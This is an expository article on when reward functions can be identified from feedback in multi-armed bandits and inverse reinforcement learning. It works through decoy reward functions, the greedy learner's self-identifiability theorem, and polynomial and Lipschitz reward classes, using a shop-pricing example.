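# Identifiability of reward functions from feedback in bandits and inverse reinforcement learning

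## What does it mean for feedback to determine a reward function?

A reward function gives the average payoff of each action an agent can take. Much of machine learning searches for behaviour that scores well on a known reward function. Often the function is unknown, and someone has to infer it from individual payoffs, a record of somebody's choices, or answers to questions like "which of these two is better?". The reward function is *identifiable* from such feedback if only one candidate fits the feedback, or if all the candidates that fit differ only in ways that do not matter. In the two main versions of the problem, either a learner sees the payoffs of its own actions, or an outsider sees an agent's actions but not the payoffs.

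### Bandits and Markov decision processes

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among actions and sees the noisy reward of the action it took, but not the rewards it would have got from the others. The name comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay differently, so the actions are called arms. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) uses the running example of a shop choosing a price for an app, where the arms are prices. When a customer arrives, the shop posts a price, and the customer buys or leaves. The reward is the price if the customer buys and zero otherwise.

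Suppose the possible prices are $4, $6 and $8, and customers buy with probability 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 respectively. The mean reward f is price times purchase probability, so f(4) = 3.60, f(6) = 4.20 and f(8) = 3.20, and $6 is the best arm. The shop knows neither the purchase probabilities nor f. *The Power of Two Choices in Dynamic Pricing* (Dai, Lin and Slivkins, 2026) studies the general version, in which each customer has a private maximum price drawn at random from an unknown distribution. The firm sees only whether the customer buys.

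Regret is the total reward lost by not always taking the best action. A shop that charges $4 loses 60 cents per customer on average, or $600 over a thousand customers. Dai and colleagues interpret regret as what the firm would pay to know the demand curve (the purchase probability at every price) in advance, say through market research. A learner is usually expected, at minimum, to have regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that its average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

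The shop usually knows something about demand before it starts. It may know that fewer people buy at higher prices, or that demand falls in a straight line. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, express such knowledge as a reward class, a known set of candidate reward functions that is assumed to contain the true one. The class can make samples from one arm informative about another. In one of their examples, the mean rewards of two arms add up to a known number, so samples from either arm reveal both means. Without that constraint, samples from one arm carry no information about the other, however many there are.

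In a bandit, today's action does not affect tomorrow's situation. When it does, the standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has states, actions, transition probabilities (how likely each next state is, given the current state and action), a reward function R(s, a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. For a shop selling coats, the state could be the number of coats left, and a low price today makes it more likely that none are left tomorrow. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, so with γ = 0.9, a dollar ten steps away is worth about 35 cents today. A policy specifies which action, or mix of actions, the agent takes in each state, and the best policy has the highest expected total discounted reward. An MDP with a single state is a bandit, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) uses this to treat both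 cases in one framework.

### Identifiability

The definition of identifiability comes from statistics. Once we specify what the learner or observer sees and how actions are chosen, each candidate reward function f implies a probability distribution P_f over the possible data. Two candidates f and g are indistinguishable if P_f = P_g, and the true reward function is identifiable within its class if no other member of the class has the same distribution.

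We call the shop's true reward function A and consider a rival, B, under which customers buy at $4, $6 and $8 with probability 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The mean rewards under B are 3.60, 3.00 and 1.60, so if B were true, the best price would be $4. If the shop charges everyone $4, customers buy with probability 0.9 under both A and B. The two functions therefore give the same probability to every possible sales record, however many customers there are.

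No method of inference gets around this, because its output depends only on the record (and perhaps some added randomness). If it returns "A" with probability q in the world where A is true, it also returns "A" with probability q in the world where B is true and "A" is wrong. Its probabilities of being right in the two worlds therefore add up to at most one, which is the total for a coin toss.

Having too little data is a different problem, which more data can fix. Suppose candidate C matches A except that 88% of customers buy at $4, rather than 90%. After 100 sales attempts at $4, the sampling error is about three percentage points, which is too large to tell A from C reliably. After 10,000 attempts, it is about 0.3 points, which is small enough to tell them apart.

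The distinction matters because better feedback can make a reward function identifiable or speed up learning one that already is. Dai and colleagues collect the known rates for learning a whole demand curve to within an error ε. A firm that posts one price to each customer needs on the order of 1/ε³ customers, while a firm that could observe the most each customer would pay would need on the order of 1/ε². For ε = 0.01, that is roughly a million customers against ten thousand, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Both kinds of feedback identify the curve, although posted prices require more customers. A firm that always charges $4 cannot identify the curve, however many customers it has.

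Feedback can also identify a reward function partially, by narrowing the candidates to a set. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) treats each piece of feedback as an inequality that the reward has to satisfy. Together, the inequalities define a region of possible rewards, and the volume of that region measures the remaining ambiguity. In the shop example, learning that $6 is the best price gives f(6) ≥ f(4) and f(6) ≥ f(8). If the shopkeeper adds that $4 does better than $8, that rules out the half of the region where f(8) is larger than f(4), but many functions still fit.

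### A learner that makes its own data

A few hundred customers at $6 would be enough to tell A and B apart, since 70% of them buy under A and 50% under B. But the shop does not charge $6, so its own records will never be enough to tell them apart. In a bandit, the distribution of the data depends on both the reward function and the learner's rule for choosing, so a question that data on every arm would answer can stay open forever. Slivkins gives the example of a learner that always chooses arm 1 and so cannot find out whether arm 2 is better.

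In pricing, each customer's decision also gives the shop some information about arms it did not try. As Slivkins notes, a customer who buys at one price would also have bought at any lower one, and a customer who refuses would have refused any higher one. Here, that information is not enough to distinguish A from B. Sales at $4 establish that at most 90% of customers would buy at $6, so f(6) is at most 5.40, and both A and B are below that limit.

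A greedy learner, which fits the reward class to its data and always takes the action that looks best, can also get stuck. Slivkins and colleagues recall the textbook failure, in which each arm gives a reward of 1 or 0, nothing links the arms, and the learner starts with one sample of each. Suppose there are two arms, and the best gives a 1 90% of the time and the other 50%. With probability 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%, the best arm's sample is a 0 and the other's is a 1. The greedy learner then picks the worse arm. That arm's average will fall towards 0.5 but can never reach 0, because its first sample was a 1. The best arm's average stays at 0, so the learner never tries it again. It loses an average of 0.4 per round forever, and nothing in its data contradicts the choice. In the shop, B could keep a greedy learner at $4 in the same way, and Slivkins and colleagues call such a candidate a decoy.

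### An outsider that sees only actions

An observer across the street might read the shop's price tag every morning but never see the till. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed this kind of problem for machine learning, where an observer measures an agent's behavior over time and tries to work out which reward it is pursuing. He also asked whether an observer could do this "by observation during, rather than after, learning". Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022) later took up that question for bandits in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*.

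The general task is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined it as extracting a reward function from the observed, optimal behaviour of an agent that has finished learning. The standard data set, as Kang (2026) describes it in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, contains states, actions and next states, but not rewards. Economists work with the same kind of data under the name dynamic discrete choice.

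*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) uses Danish car taxes to explain why one would estimate a reward function rather than just copy behaviour. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily and with little variation, so past records could not show directly how buyers would respond to a much lower tax, and a model that copied past behaviour could not have predicted it. Economists instead estimated buyers' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then computed how buyers with those preferences would behave under other rates.

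Unlike a learner with its own payoffs, the outsider has to assume how the agent's actions depend on its reward. A $6 price tag is evidence about f only if the shop is trying to earn money and is reasonably good at it. The outsider can assume that the agent acts optimally, or that it is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that it chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(f(a)/τ), where a higher temperature τ makes its choices noisier. (In an MDP, the long-run value of the action replaces f(a).) At τ = 1, our shop would charge $4 on 29% of days, $6 on 52% and $8 on 19%. As τ falls towards zero, it would charge $6 on nearly all days.

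Rawat and Rust explain that econometricians attribute the noise in an agent's choices to circumstances that the agent sees and the observer does not, while IRL researchers assume the agent directly prefers to randomise. Kang proves that, with the units matched, the two models produce exactly the same distribution of recorded behaviour. This is a small identification failure in its own right, because no amount of choice data can show which explanation is true.

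The forms of feedback that matter most for the rest of the subject are these.

| Feedback | What the data contain | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Own rewards | Each action and its noisy reward | The price and the takings for every customer |
| Optimal actions | The actions of an agent that already acts optimally | The price tag once the shop has found its best price |
| Noisy actions | How often a Boltzmann-rational agent takes each action | The share of days at each price |
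| Actions during learning | The whole sequence of actions, in order | The price tag on every day since opening |
| Comparisons | Which of two actions, or two courses of action, somebody prefers | The shopkeeper's answer to "$4 or $8?" |

For comparisons, *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) first finds all the rewards that produce the same distribution of feedback, then examines what one can still guarantee without knowing which of them is true. The same two steps would suit any row of the table. What one can guarantee depends on what the reward is for.

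### Three targets

The least demanding target is the best action (in an MDP, the best policy). An adviser whose only job is to tell the shop what to charge needs to know that $6 is the best price, but can be very wrong about everything else.

A harder target is the reward function up to harmless changes. Adding a dollar to f at every price, or doubling f everywhere, doesn't change the best price or the ranking of the others. Similarly, in an MDP that runs forever, adding a constant c to every reward raises the value of every policy by c/(1 − γ), and multiplying every reward by a positive number scales all the values equally. (If the agent can end the task early, adding a constant can change the best policy, because a bonus on every step is a reason to keep going.) MDPs also allow potential shaping, which moves reward between time steps without changing the best policies. In the shop, shifting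 and rescaling f preserve the ratio of the suboptimality gaps, the amounts by which the other arms fall short of the best one. The gaps are 0.60 for $4 and 1.00 for $8, so this target requires knowing that the gap for $8 is five-thirds the gap for $4, which a ranking doesn't show. Guo and colleagues also distinguish ranking the arms from estimating their rewards, and consider estimation much harder.

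The most demanding target is the exact reward, here $3.60, $4.20 and $3.20. The shop needs these values to know whether it can pay the rent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues order their measures of error in a similar way. The weakest measures only how well the action that looks best under the inferred reward does under the true one, and the strongest measures how close the inferred reward is to the true reward at every action.

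A learner that samples every arm often enough can learn the exact rewards, since it sees them directly. An observer who sees only the learner's choices normally can't do this without extra information, because any natural agent behaves the same way when all its rewards rise by a constant. Guo and colleagues therefore tell their observer the best arm's mean reward from the start, but not which arm it is. They note that one could instead drop this assumption and ask the observer to estimate only the gaps between the best arm's mean reward and those of the other arms.

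## When does a learner that sees its own rewards settle on the wrong action for good?

A greedy learner never tries an arm just to learn about it. Slivkins and colleagues give practical reasons for wanting such a learner. Trying an unpromising option is worse for the customer who gets it and mostly benefits later customers, and an online platform can't force its users to buy and review unfamiliar products. A crowd of users who each pick whatever past reviews favour also behaves like a greedy learner. Such a learner can get stuck on the worse of two arms if their mean rewards are unrelated, but not if the means add up to a known number. In 2025, Slivkins and colleagues proved which property separates these cases for every finite reward class.

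### Decoys and self-identifiability

The theorem concerns a bandit with K arms and a finite reward class F that contains the true reward function, f\*. Each reward is the arm's mean plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and each function in F has a single best arm. The learner starts with T₀ rounds of warm-up data, in which it did not choose the arms. In each later round, it finds the function in F with the smallest sum of squared errors on all the data so far and takes that function's best arm.

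If the learner has N(a) samples of arm a, with average reward r̄(a), the best-fitting function is the one that minimises

Σₐ N(a) · (r̄(a) − f(a))².

The fit therefore favours functions that match each arm's average observed reward, weighting each arm in proportion to its number of samples. If the learner stops taking an arm, that arm's average stops changing, however misleading it is.

A suboptimal arm a is self-identifiable if it is suboptimal under every function f in F with f(a) = f\*(a). In other words, knowing only F and the exact mean reward of a is enough to prove that a is not the best arm. The problem (f\*, F) is self-identifiable if every suboptimal arm is.

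A decoy is a function f_dec in F whose best arm, a_dec, satisfies

f_dec(a_dec) = f\*(a_dec) < f\*(a\*),

where a\* is the arm that is truly best. If the decoy is the learner's best fit, the learner takes a_dec, and the rewards it gets have exactly the mean that the decoy predicts.

A problem is self-identifiable exactly when F contains no decoy. Suppose first that some suboptimal arm a is not self-identifiable. Then F contains a function f with f(a) = f\*(a) under which a is the best arm. Since a is suboptimal under f\*, f\*(a) < f\*(a\*), so f is a decoy with a as its decoy arm. Conversely, suppose that F contains a decoy with best arm a_dec. This arm is suboptimal under f\*, but a learner can't tell that from the arm's mean reward alone, because the mean is the same under the decoy. So a_dec is not self-identifiable.

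The inequality in the definition implies that a decoy's best arm has a lower reward than the truly best arm. Two functions therefore can't be decoys for each other, and a function whose best value is the lowest in the class has no decoy. If the best value is known in advance, and is therefore the same for every function in F, no function in F can be a decoy for another.

### Some small classes

We can write a reward function as a list of mean rewards, so (2, 1) has mean 2 on arm 1 and mean 1 on arm 2. (The theorem keeps all means between 0 and 1, but dividing them all by the same constant doesn't change which functions are decoys.) Slivkins and colleagues consider the class {(2, 1), (0.5, 1)}. If (2, 1) is true, a learner on arm 2 sees rewards that average 1. Both functions have this mean on arm 2, and arm 2 is the best arm under (0.5, 1), so (0.5, 1) is a decoy. If (0.5, 1) is true, a learner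 on arm 1 sees rewards that average 0.5, which rules out (2, 1) and shows that arm 2 is better. Whether the problem is self-identifiable therefore depends on which function is true.

In this example, both functions have the same squared error on rewards from arm 2, so the fit depends only on the average reward of arm 1. The learner picks (0.5, 1) when that average is below 1.25, the midpoint between 0.5 and 2. Suppose that (2, 1) is true, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the warm-up consists of one sample of each arm. The sample from arm 1 falls below 1.25 with probability 23%. The learner then takes arm 2, never samples arm 1 again, and loses 1 per round forever. If the first sample is above 1.25, later rewards from arm 1 can still pull the average below it, which raises the total probability of a permanent mistake to about 31%.

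If (0.5, 1) is true, the warm-up misleads the learner just as often. With probability 23%, the sample from arm 1 is above 1.25 and the learner starts on arm 1. But further samples bring that arm's average back towards 0.5, and once it drops below 1.25, the learner moves to arm 2 and stays there.

In the class {(3, 1), (2, 1)}, arm 1 is best under both functions, so neither is a decoy for the other. The greedy learner takes arm 1 in every round after the warm-up. Slivkins and colleagues use this class to show that a problem can be self-identifiable even if the learner doesn't know whether the best arm's value is 3 or 2.

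Self-identifiability doesn't require the learner to learn the whole reward function either. Suppose the class is {(3, 1), (3, 2)} and the true function is (3, 1). After the warm-up, the greedy learner takes arm 1 in every round and sees rewards that average 3, which both functions predict. It may never find out whether arm 2 has mean reward 1 or 2, but it has no further regret.

A conference poster by Slivkins and colleagues includes a class of three reward functions over three arms, {(2, 1, 3), (2, 3, 1), (7, 6, 5)}, with (2, 1, 3) true. A learner that knows arm 1's mean reward is 2 can rule out (7, 6, 5). The best arm is arm 3 under one of the remaining functions and arm 2 under the other, so arm 1 can't be the best. A learner that knows arm 2's mean reward is 1 can rule out everything except the true function, under which arm 3 is best. Each suboptimal arm's mean is therefore enough to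 reject that arm, even though arm 1's mean doesn't show which arm is best.

If the arms' means can vary independently, almost every problem has a decoy. One can construct it by keeping the mean of a suboptimal arm fixed and lowering all the others below it. This fails only if that suboptimal arm has the lowest mean the class allows. Constraints between the means can make the construction impossible. For example, if two means must add up to 1 and one arm has a mean of 0.3, the other must have a mean of 0.7, so no function in the class can keep the first arm at 0.3 and make it the best.

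### The theorem

The theorem measures how hard it is to tell functions apart by the function gap, Γ. For a function f in F, Γ(f) is the smallest non-zero difference between f and any other member of the class on any arm:

Γ(f) = min |f(a) − g(a)|, over all g in F and all arms a with g(a) ≠ f(a).

For (2, 1, 3) in the three-arm class above, Γ is 2. A finite class has only finitely many such differences, so Γ is always positive.

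The theorem has two halves, in which O(·) hides a constant factor that doesn't depend on the problem.

- **Without a decoy**, the greedy learner's expected regret after t rounds is at most T₀ + (K/Γ(f\*))² · O(log t), whatever the warm-up data.
- **With a decoy**, and with one warm-up sample of each arm, there is a positive probability p_dec that the greedy learner takes a_dec in every round after the warm-up. This probability is at least e^(−O(K/Γ(f_dec)²)).

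Each round on a_dec costs f\*(a\*) − f\*(a_dec) on average, so if a decoy exists, expected regret is at least

(t − T₀) · p_dec · (f\*(a\*) − f\*(a_dec)),

which grows in proportion to t. With this warm-up, the greedy learner's expected regret on a finite class is therefore either at most logarithmic or linear, with nothing in between. The result also classifies each problem individually, rather than only describing the worst problem in a class. In {(2, 1), (0.5, 1)}, for instance, it gives opposite answers for the two possible truths.

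### How the learner gets stuck

The proof for problems with a decoy uses two events. In this part of the proof, Γ means the decoy's function gap, Γ(f_dec).

- **E1:** for every arm other than a_dec, the warm-up sample is within Γ/2 of the mean that the decoy gives that arm.
- **E2:** in every round after the warm-up, the average reward from a_dec so far is within Γ/2 of its true mean.

If both events happen, the decoy fits the data better than any other function g in F. The two have the same error on arms where they agree. They disagree on at least one arm, and on every such arm their values are at least Γ apart. The average reward there is within Γ/2 of the decoy's value, so it is closer to that value than to g's, and the decoy has the smaller error.

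The learner therefore takes a_dec and observes another reward from that arm. The warm-up samples in E1 are still the only data on the other arms. Under E2, the new average for a_dec is also within Γ/2 of its true mean, so the decoy is still the best fit. The same argument applies to every later round.

Only E1 requires misleading data, since the warm-up samples from the other arms, including the best one, have to look like the decoy's predictions. E2 only requires the average reward from a_dec to stay close to its true mean, which the decoy predicts correctly. A learner can therefore get stuck because of K − 1 unlucky samples and remain stuck even if all its later data are representative.

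The two events concern different arms, so they are independent, and the probability of both is the product of their probabilities. E1 requires each sample to land in a window of width Γ. Because the noise is Gaussian and all the means are between 0 and 1, each sample does so with probability at least cΓ for some constant c. The probability of E1 is therefore at least (cΓ)^(K−1).

For E2, the appendix by Slivkins and colleagues uses noise with a standard deviation comparable to Γ, although their model fixes it at 1. The theorem's bound still holds when the standard deviation is 1. Šidák's inequality, a standard result about Gaussian variables, implies that the probability that all the averages stay within Γ/2 of the true mean is at least the product of the probabilities for each number of samples. That product is at least e^(−C/Γ²) for some constant C. Multiplying by the probability of E1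 gives a bound of the form e^(−O(K/Γ²)).

### Why the learner recovers when there is no decoy

If the problem is self-identifiable, the proof shows that the greedy learner can take a suboptimal arm a only a limited number of times in the first t rounds. Here Γ means the true function's gap, Γ(f\*).

With high probability, every arm's average stays within about √(log t / N) of its true mean, where N is the number of samples of that arm. The least-squares sum multiplies the square of this gap by N, so each arm adds at most a constant times log t to the error of f\*. Over K arms, the total error is at most of order K log t.

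Let g be a function that gives arm a the wrong mean, so that g(a) differs from f\*(a) by at least Γ. Once the learner has enough samples of a, the average r̄(a) is within Γ/2 of f\*(a), so it is at least Γ/2 away from g(a). Arm a alone then adds at least N(a) · Γ²/4 to the error of g. When N(a) exceeds a suitable multiple of K log t / Γ², this contribution is larger than the total error of f\*, so g can't be the best fit.

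From then on, the best-fitting function gives arm a its true mean. Because the problem is self-identifiable, a is suboptimal under any such function, so the greedy learner doesn't take it. The learner therefore takes each suboptimal arm in at most about K log t / Γ² rounds. There are fewer than K such arms, and each wrong choice adds at most 1 to the regret, so the regret is at most of order (K/Γ)² log t. The averages stray too far from the true means with probability at most 1/t. The regret is then at most t, so this case adds at most 1 to the expected regret.

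The proof doesn't show that the learner ever finds f\*. The best-fitting function can be wrong about arms the learner has rarely taken, as long as it gives the correct mean for every arm the learner keeps taking.

### Without decoys, almost any learner succeeds

The greedy learner succeeds on self-identifiable problems because it stops taking an arm once the data establish the arm's mean and that mean shows that the arm is suboptimal. Slivkins and colleagues call any learner that does this *information-aware*. They prove that every information-aware learner has sublinear regret on a self-identifiable problem if its confidence level is high enough (an error probability of 1/T over T rounds).

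After about log T / Γ² samples of a suboptimal arm, the learner's margin of error is small enough to rule out all but one of the values that functions in F assign to that arm. With high probability, the remaining value is the arm's true mean. Since there are no decoys, this mean proves the arm suboptimal, and the learner drops it. The learner also drops any other suboptimal arm it samples this often, so it eventually settles on the best arm.

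How the learner chooses among the arms it hasn't dropped makes little difference. It could choose at random, or even always take the arm that looks worst, and still end up on the best arm. The definition excludes learners that ignore their data, such as one that takes the same arm forever regardless of the rewards.

Slivkins and colleagues conclude that the greedy learner succeeds because self-identifiable problems are easy, not because greedy choice is a clever strategy. When there is a decoy, being information-aware is no longer enough. A learner may take a_dec forever without breaking the rule, because the mean reward of a_dec doesn't prove that a_dec is suboptimal.

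### How likely is a permanent mistake?

The theorem's lower bound on p_dec can be tiny. With ten arms and Γ = 0.1, K/Γ² is 1,000, so if the hidden constant were 1, the bound would be e^(−1000), or less than one in 10⁴³⁴. Nobody would see a failure that rare, although expected regret would still be linear. The guarantee for self-identifiable problems can also be weak. Here (K/Γ)² is 10,000, and with a hidden constant of 1, the regret bound would be worse than the trivial bound of 1 per round for about the first 100,000 rounds. In their poster, Slivkins and colleagues list "(possibly) very weak constants" among the caveats.

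The failure can be common even when the lower bound is small, as the shop example shows. Suppose the reward class contains only the true function A, with mean rewards of 3.60, 4.20 and 3.20 at $4, $6 and $8, and the decoy B, with 3.60, 3.00 and 1.60. The shop tries each price on one customer and then becomes greedy. Under A, the customer at $8 refuses with probability 60%. A refusal there adds 3.20² = 10.24 to A's squared error but only 1.60² = 2.56 to B's. B then fits better whatever the customer at $6 does. A purchase at $6 adds 3.24 to A's error and 9.00 to B's, which is too small a difference to offset the refusal at $8, and a refusal at $6 favours B even more. So with probability at least 60%, the shop's first greedy choice is $4, and it stays there because A and B have the same mean reward at that price.

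Slivkins and colleagues also obtain a much stronger lower bound for the special case where the decoy arm always gives exactly its mean reward and only the other arms are noisy. E2 then holds automatically, and p_dec is at least of order (Δ/√K)^(K−1), where Δ is the difference between the decoy's best and second-best means. With three arms and Δ = 0.1, this is about 1 in 300, ignoring constants. At Γ = 0.1, the general bound would be e^(−300).

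### More warm-up data and a little exploration

In the theorem, "failure" means linear regret for some warm-up data consisting of one sample of each arm. More warm-up data can make failure much less likely. In the class {(2, 1), (0.5, 1)}, with (2, 1) true, the chance that the learner starts on the wrong arm is 23% with one warm-up sample of arm 1, 0.9% with ten, and about 0.04% with twenty.

Warm-up data help much less when the arms are hard to tell apart. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) examines learners that start with N₀ samples of each of two unrelated arms. One obvious way for them to fail is to draw only zeros from the better arm, which becomes exponentially less likely as N₀ grows. But the paper proves that if the arms' means are close enough, the probability of failure is at least of order 1/√N₀, so a hundred times as much warm-up data reduces this lower bound only tenfold. Each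 wrong choice loses little reward when the means are this close, but the learner keeps making it.

No fixed amount of exploration is enough for every problem. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) considers learners that explore for a fixed number of rounds, on a schedule chosen without looking at the data, and then always take the arm with the highest average reward. For every such schedule, it constructs a problem with unrelated arms on which expected regret is linear, because with positive probability the best arm gives no reward during exploration while another arm gives a reward every time.

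Some exploration may also happen without anyone planning it, because people who make several choices have a reason to experiment. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) studies whether this prevents permanent mistakes. In its main model, agents arrive one after another, and each makes m choices between two arms that give a reward of 0 or 1. Each agent sees every earlier choice and its outcome, updates a shared prior, and cares only about their own rewards. Each use of an arm subtracts a small amount from the agent's total reward, and agents can skip a round.

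This kind of self-interest is enough in an easy version of the problem, where each arm always gives the same reward and each agent makes two choices and keeps only the better result. The first agent tries both arms, and everyone afterwards knows which is better. But Banihashem and colleagues prove that with random rewards and the main model's costs, for any fixed m, agents have a positive probability of never choosing the better arm again after a limited number of tries. Regret averaged over the prior therefore grows linearly. This holds for every prior and cost in their model, whether agents care about the sum of their rewards, the best one or the worst one.

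### When the true function is outside the class

Both halves of the theorem assume that F contains the true reward function. Without this assumption, a learner can settle on the wrong arm even if F contains no decoys. Suppose F is {(3, 1), (2, 1)} but the true reward function is (0.5, 1). Arm 1 is best under both candidates, so with probability 1 the greedy learner takes it in every round after the warm-up and loses 0.5 per round. The rewards average 0.5, far from both 3 and 2, but a least-squares fit still returns one of the two candidates. To notice the problem, the learner would need to check separately whether the best-fitting function fits well.

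The theorem also requires a finite class, because Γ can be zero in an infinite one. For common infinite classes, such as linear or polynomial functions, Slivkins and colleagues either round the functions to a grid or replace Γ with an explicit margin. They also extend the result to problems with contexts and to more general feedback. *When Can Pure Exploitation Succeed in Linear RL?* (Saravanan and Salla, 2026) adapts decoys to a class of MDPs. There, a decoy for a suboptimal policy is another environment in which that policy is optimal and produces the same distribution of states, actions and rewards as in the true environment.

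## Do smoothness or polynomial assumptions rule out rival reward functions?

A shop that knows what it earns when it charges $6 seems to know something about what it would earn at $6.10. Smoothness and polynomial assumptions link the arms (here, prices) in this way. For example, the mean reward might be a polynomial in the price, or it might change by only a limited amount per dollar. How much such an assumption helps depends on how many arms' exact mean rewards would determine the whole function, and on whether a greedy learner ever learns those means.

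### How many arms determine the function

Suppose that each arm is a number a and the mean reward is a polynomial of degree p:

f(a) = θ₀ + θ₁a + … + θₚaᵖ.

Each arm's exact mean gives one linear equation in the p + 1 unknown coefficients. The means at p + 1 distinct arms a₀, …, aₚ give the system

θ₀ + θ₁a₀ + … + θₚa₀ᵖ = f(a₀)
⋮
θ₀ + θ₁aₚ + … + θₚaₚᵖ = f(aₚ).

This system has exactly one solution. If two different polynomials of degree at most p both solved it, their difference would be zero at p + 1 points, but a non-zero polynomial of degree at most p has at most p roots.

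Three arms are enough to identify a quadratic θ₀ + θ₁a + θ₂a². Suppose the means at 0, 0.5 and 1 are 0.44, 0.79 and 0.64. The mean at 0 gives θ₀ = 0.44, and the other two give 0.5θ₁ + 0.25θ₂ = 0.35 and θ₁ + θ₂ = 0.20. So θ₁ = 1.2 and θ₂ = −1, and the function is 0.44 + 1.2a − a² = 0.8 − (a − 0.6)². The best arm is therefore 0.6, which is not one of the three arms tried. Two arms are not enough, because adding any multiple of a(a − 0.5) changes the function without changing its values at 0 and 0.5.

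*Going Beyond Linear RL* (2021) contains a similar result for polynomials in several variables. If the family of polynomials has dimension D, more than 2D random samples determine the function with probability 1, even if all of them come from one tiny region. But the result assumes noiseless samples. Noise matters a great deal when the arms are close together. For a quadratic measured at 0, 0.1 and 0.2, the prediction at 1 is

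f(1) = 36f(0) − 80f(0.1) + 45f(0.2),

so an error of 0.01 in the mean at 0.1 becomes an error of 0.8 at the far end. More samples would shrink the error, so the function is still identifiable, just very slow to learn from there.

A Lipschitz assumption is much weaker. It says that |f(a) − f(a′)| ≤ L·|a − a′| for a known constant L, so the reward can't change faster than L per unit. If L = 1 and the means at 0.4 and 0.6 are both 0.5, then f(0.5) lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and every value in that range is possible. A finer set of arms narrows the range, but no finite set closes it everywhere. (The one exception is a gap across which the reward changes as fast as L allows, where the function has to be a straight line.)

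The same contrast appears in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which studies rewards that may change suddenly. To notice a change, the learner has to keep testing some arms. When the reward depends on a vector of parameters, it can test any maximal set of linearly independent arms, which means p + 1 arms for a polynomial of degree p. For Lipschitz rewards, it needs a grid over the whole space, with spacing that depends on the smallest change it must detect. With a Lipschitz constant of 1 and arms between 0 and 1, the paper's construction uses 21 arms to detect every change of at least 0.1, and 9,261 if the arms are three-dimensional.

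### A parabola with a decoy

A greedy learner may try p + 1 arms during the warm-up and still go wrong, because it has only one noisy sample of most of them. Consider the 11 arms 0, 0.1, …, 1 and rewards of the form h − b(a − m)², with peak height h, curvature b and peak position m. Let the true function be the one from the last example,

f\*(a) = 0.8 − (a − 0.6)²,

and compare it with

f_dec(a) = 0.64 − (a − 0.2)².

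The second parabola, f_dec, peaks at 0.2 with a value of 0.64, which is also the true mean there (0.8 − 0.4²). So f_dec is a decoy, because its best arm is suboptimal under f\* and it predicts that arm's mean correctly. The difference f_dec − f\* is 0.16 − 0.8a, which is zero only at a = 0.2, so enough samples from any other arm would rule out f_dec. But a greedy learner that has fitted f_dec chooses 0.2 in every round and loses 0.16 each time.

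This needn't be rare. Suppose these two parabolas are the only candidates, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the warm-up consists of one sample of each arm. The decoy then has a 28% chance of fitting the warm-up data better, and if it does, the learner never leaves 0.2.

Knowing the curvature doesn't help, since both parabolas have b = 1. In general, for any m′ ≠ m, the parabola with the same curvature and a peak of height h − b(m − m′)² at m′ is a decoy, provided the class allows that height. Knowing the peak height would help, because if the shop knew that its best price earned exactly 0.8, it could reject arm 0.2 from that arm's mean of 0.64 alone.

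Slivkins and colleagues prove a version of this for parabolas whose parameters lie on a grid. The decoy in their lemma has its peak moved by one grid step ε and lowered by bε². This requires only that m ≥ ε and h ≥ bε², so almost every parabola in the class has a decoy. But this decoy guarantees a loss of only bε² per round. With b = 1 and ε = 0.01, that is 0.0001 per round, or 100 over a million rounds. The class can also contain decoys that guarantee much larger losses than the one in the proof. For example, it includes the decoy at 0.2 when ε = 0.1.

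Assuming differentiability doesn't rule out decoys either. Both parabolas have derivatives of every order, so any smoothness class that includes all such functions with moderate slopes includes both of them. Enlarging a reward class can add decoys but can't remove any, so a learner that assumes only smoothness has at least as many decoys as one that knows the reward is a parabola.

### Higher degrees

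The construction for a general polynomial shifts the true function to the left by some amount s and then lowers it:

f_dec(a) = f\*(a + s) − [f\*(a\*) − f\*(a\* − s)].

The peak moves from a\* to a\* − s. The value there is f\*(a\*) minus the bracket, which leaves f\*(a\* − s), the true mean of that arm. If f\* is a polynomial, f_dec is a polynomial with the same degree and leading coefficient, because shifting changes neither. With s = 0.4, the formula turns the parabola 0.8 − (a − 0.6)² into the decoy above.

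Slivkins and colleagues use s = ε, one step of a grid of arms between 0 and 1/2, and they need several conditions to keep the decoy inside the class. The best arm must be unique and larger than ε, so that it can move left. Its reward must also exceed the reward at every grid point beyond 1/2, because the shift brings one of those points into range. Every coefficient except the leading one must be at least 5ε from the limits of its allowed range, because the shift changes these coefficients slightly.

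Each coefficient must also lie on a grid. The coefficient of a^q moves in steps of ε^(p+1−q), so lower-order coefficients have finer grids. Expanding (a + ε)^i adds terms containing powers of ε, and the steps are just fine enough for the new coefficients to stay on their grids. For a cubic with ε = 0.1, the leading coefficient moves in steps of 0.1 and the constant term in steps of 0.0001.

### Lipschitz and linear rewards

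With Lipschitz rewards, decoys are even easier to build, because the learner can't infer much about distant arms. Take any suboptimal arm a₀ with a positive mean and put a tent over it:

f_dec(a) = max(0, f\*(a₀) − D(a₀, a)),

where D(a₀, a) is the largest difference in reward that the Lipschitz condition allows between the two arms. The tent has the correct height at a₀ and falls away on all sides as steeply as the condition permits. (The paper prints "min" instead of "max". That can't be meant, because it would give a₀ a mean of 0.) For the true parabola above and L = 2, the tent over 0.2 reaches zero before 0.6, so the decoy gives the best arm a mean of 0 instead of 0.8. Every suboptimal arm with a positive mean can trap the learner in this way, whereas the published polynomial lemma provides only one decoy arm.

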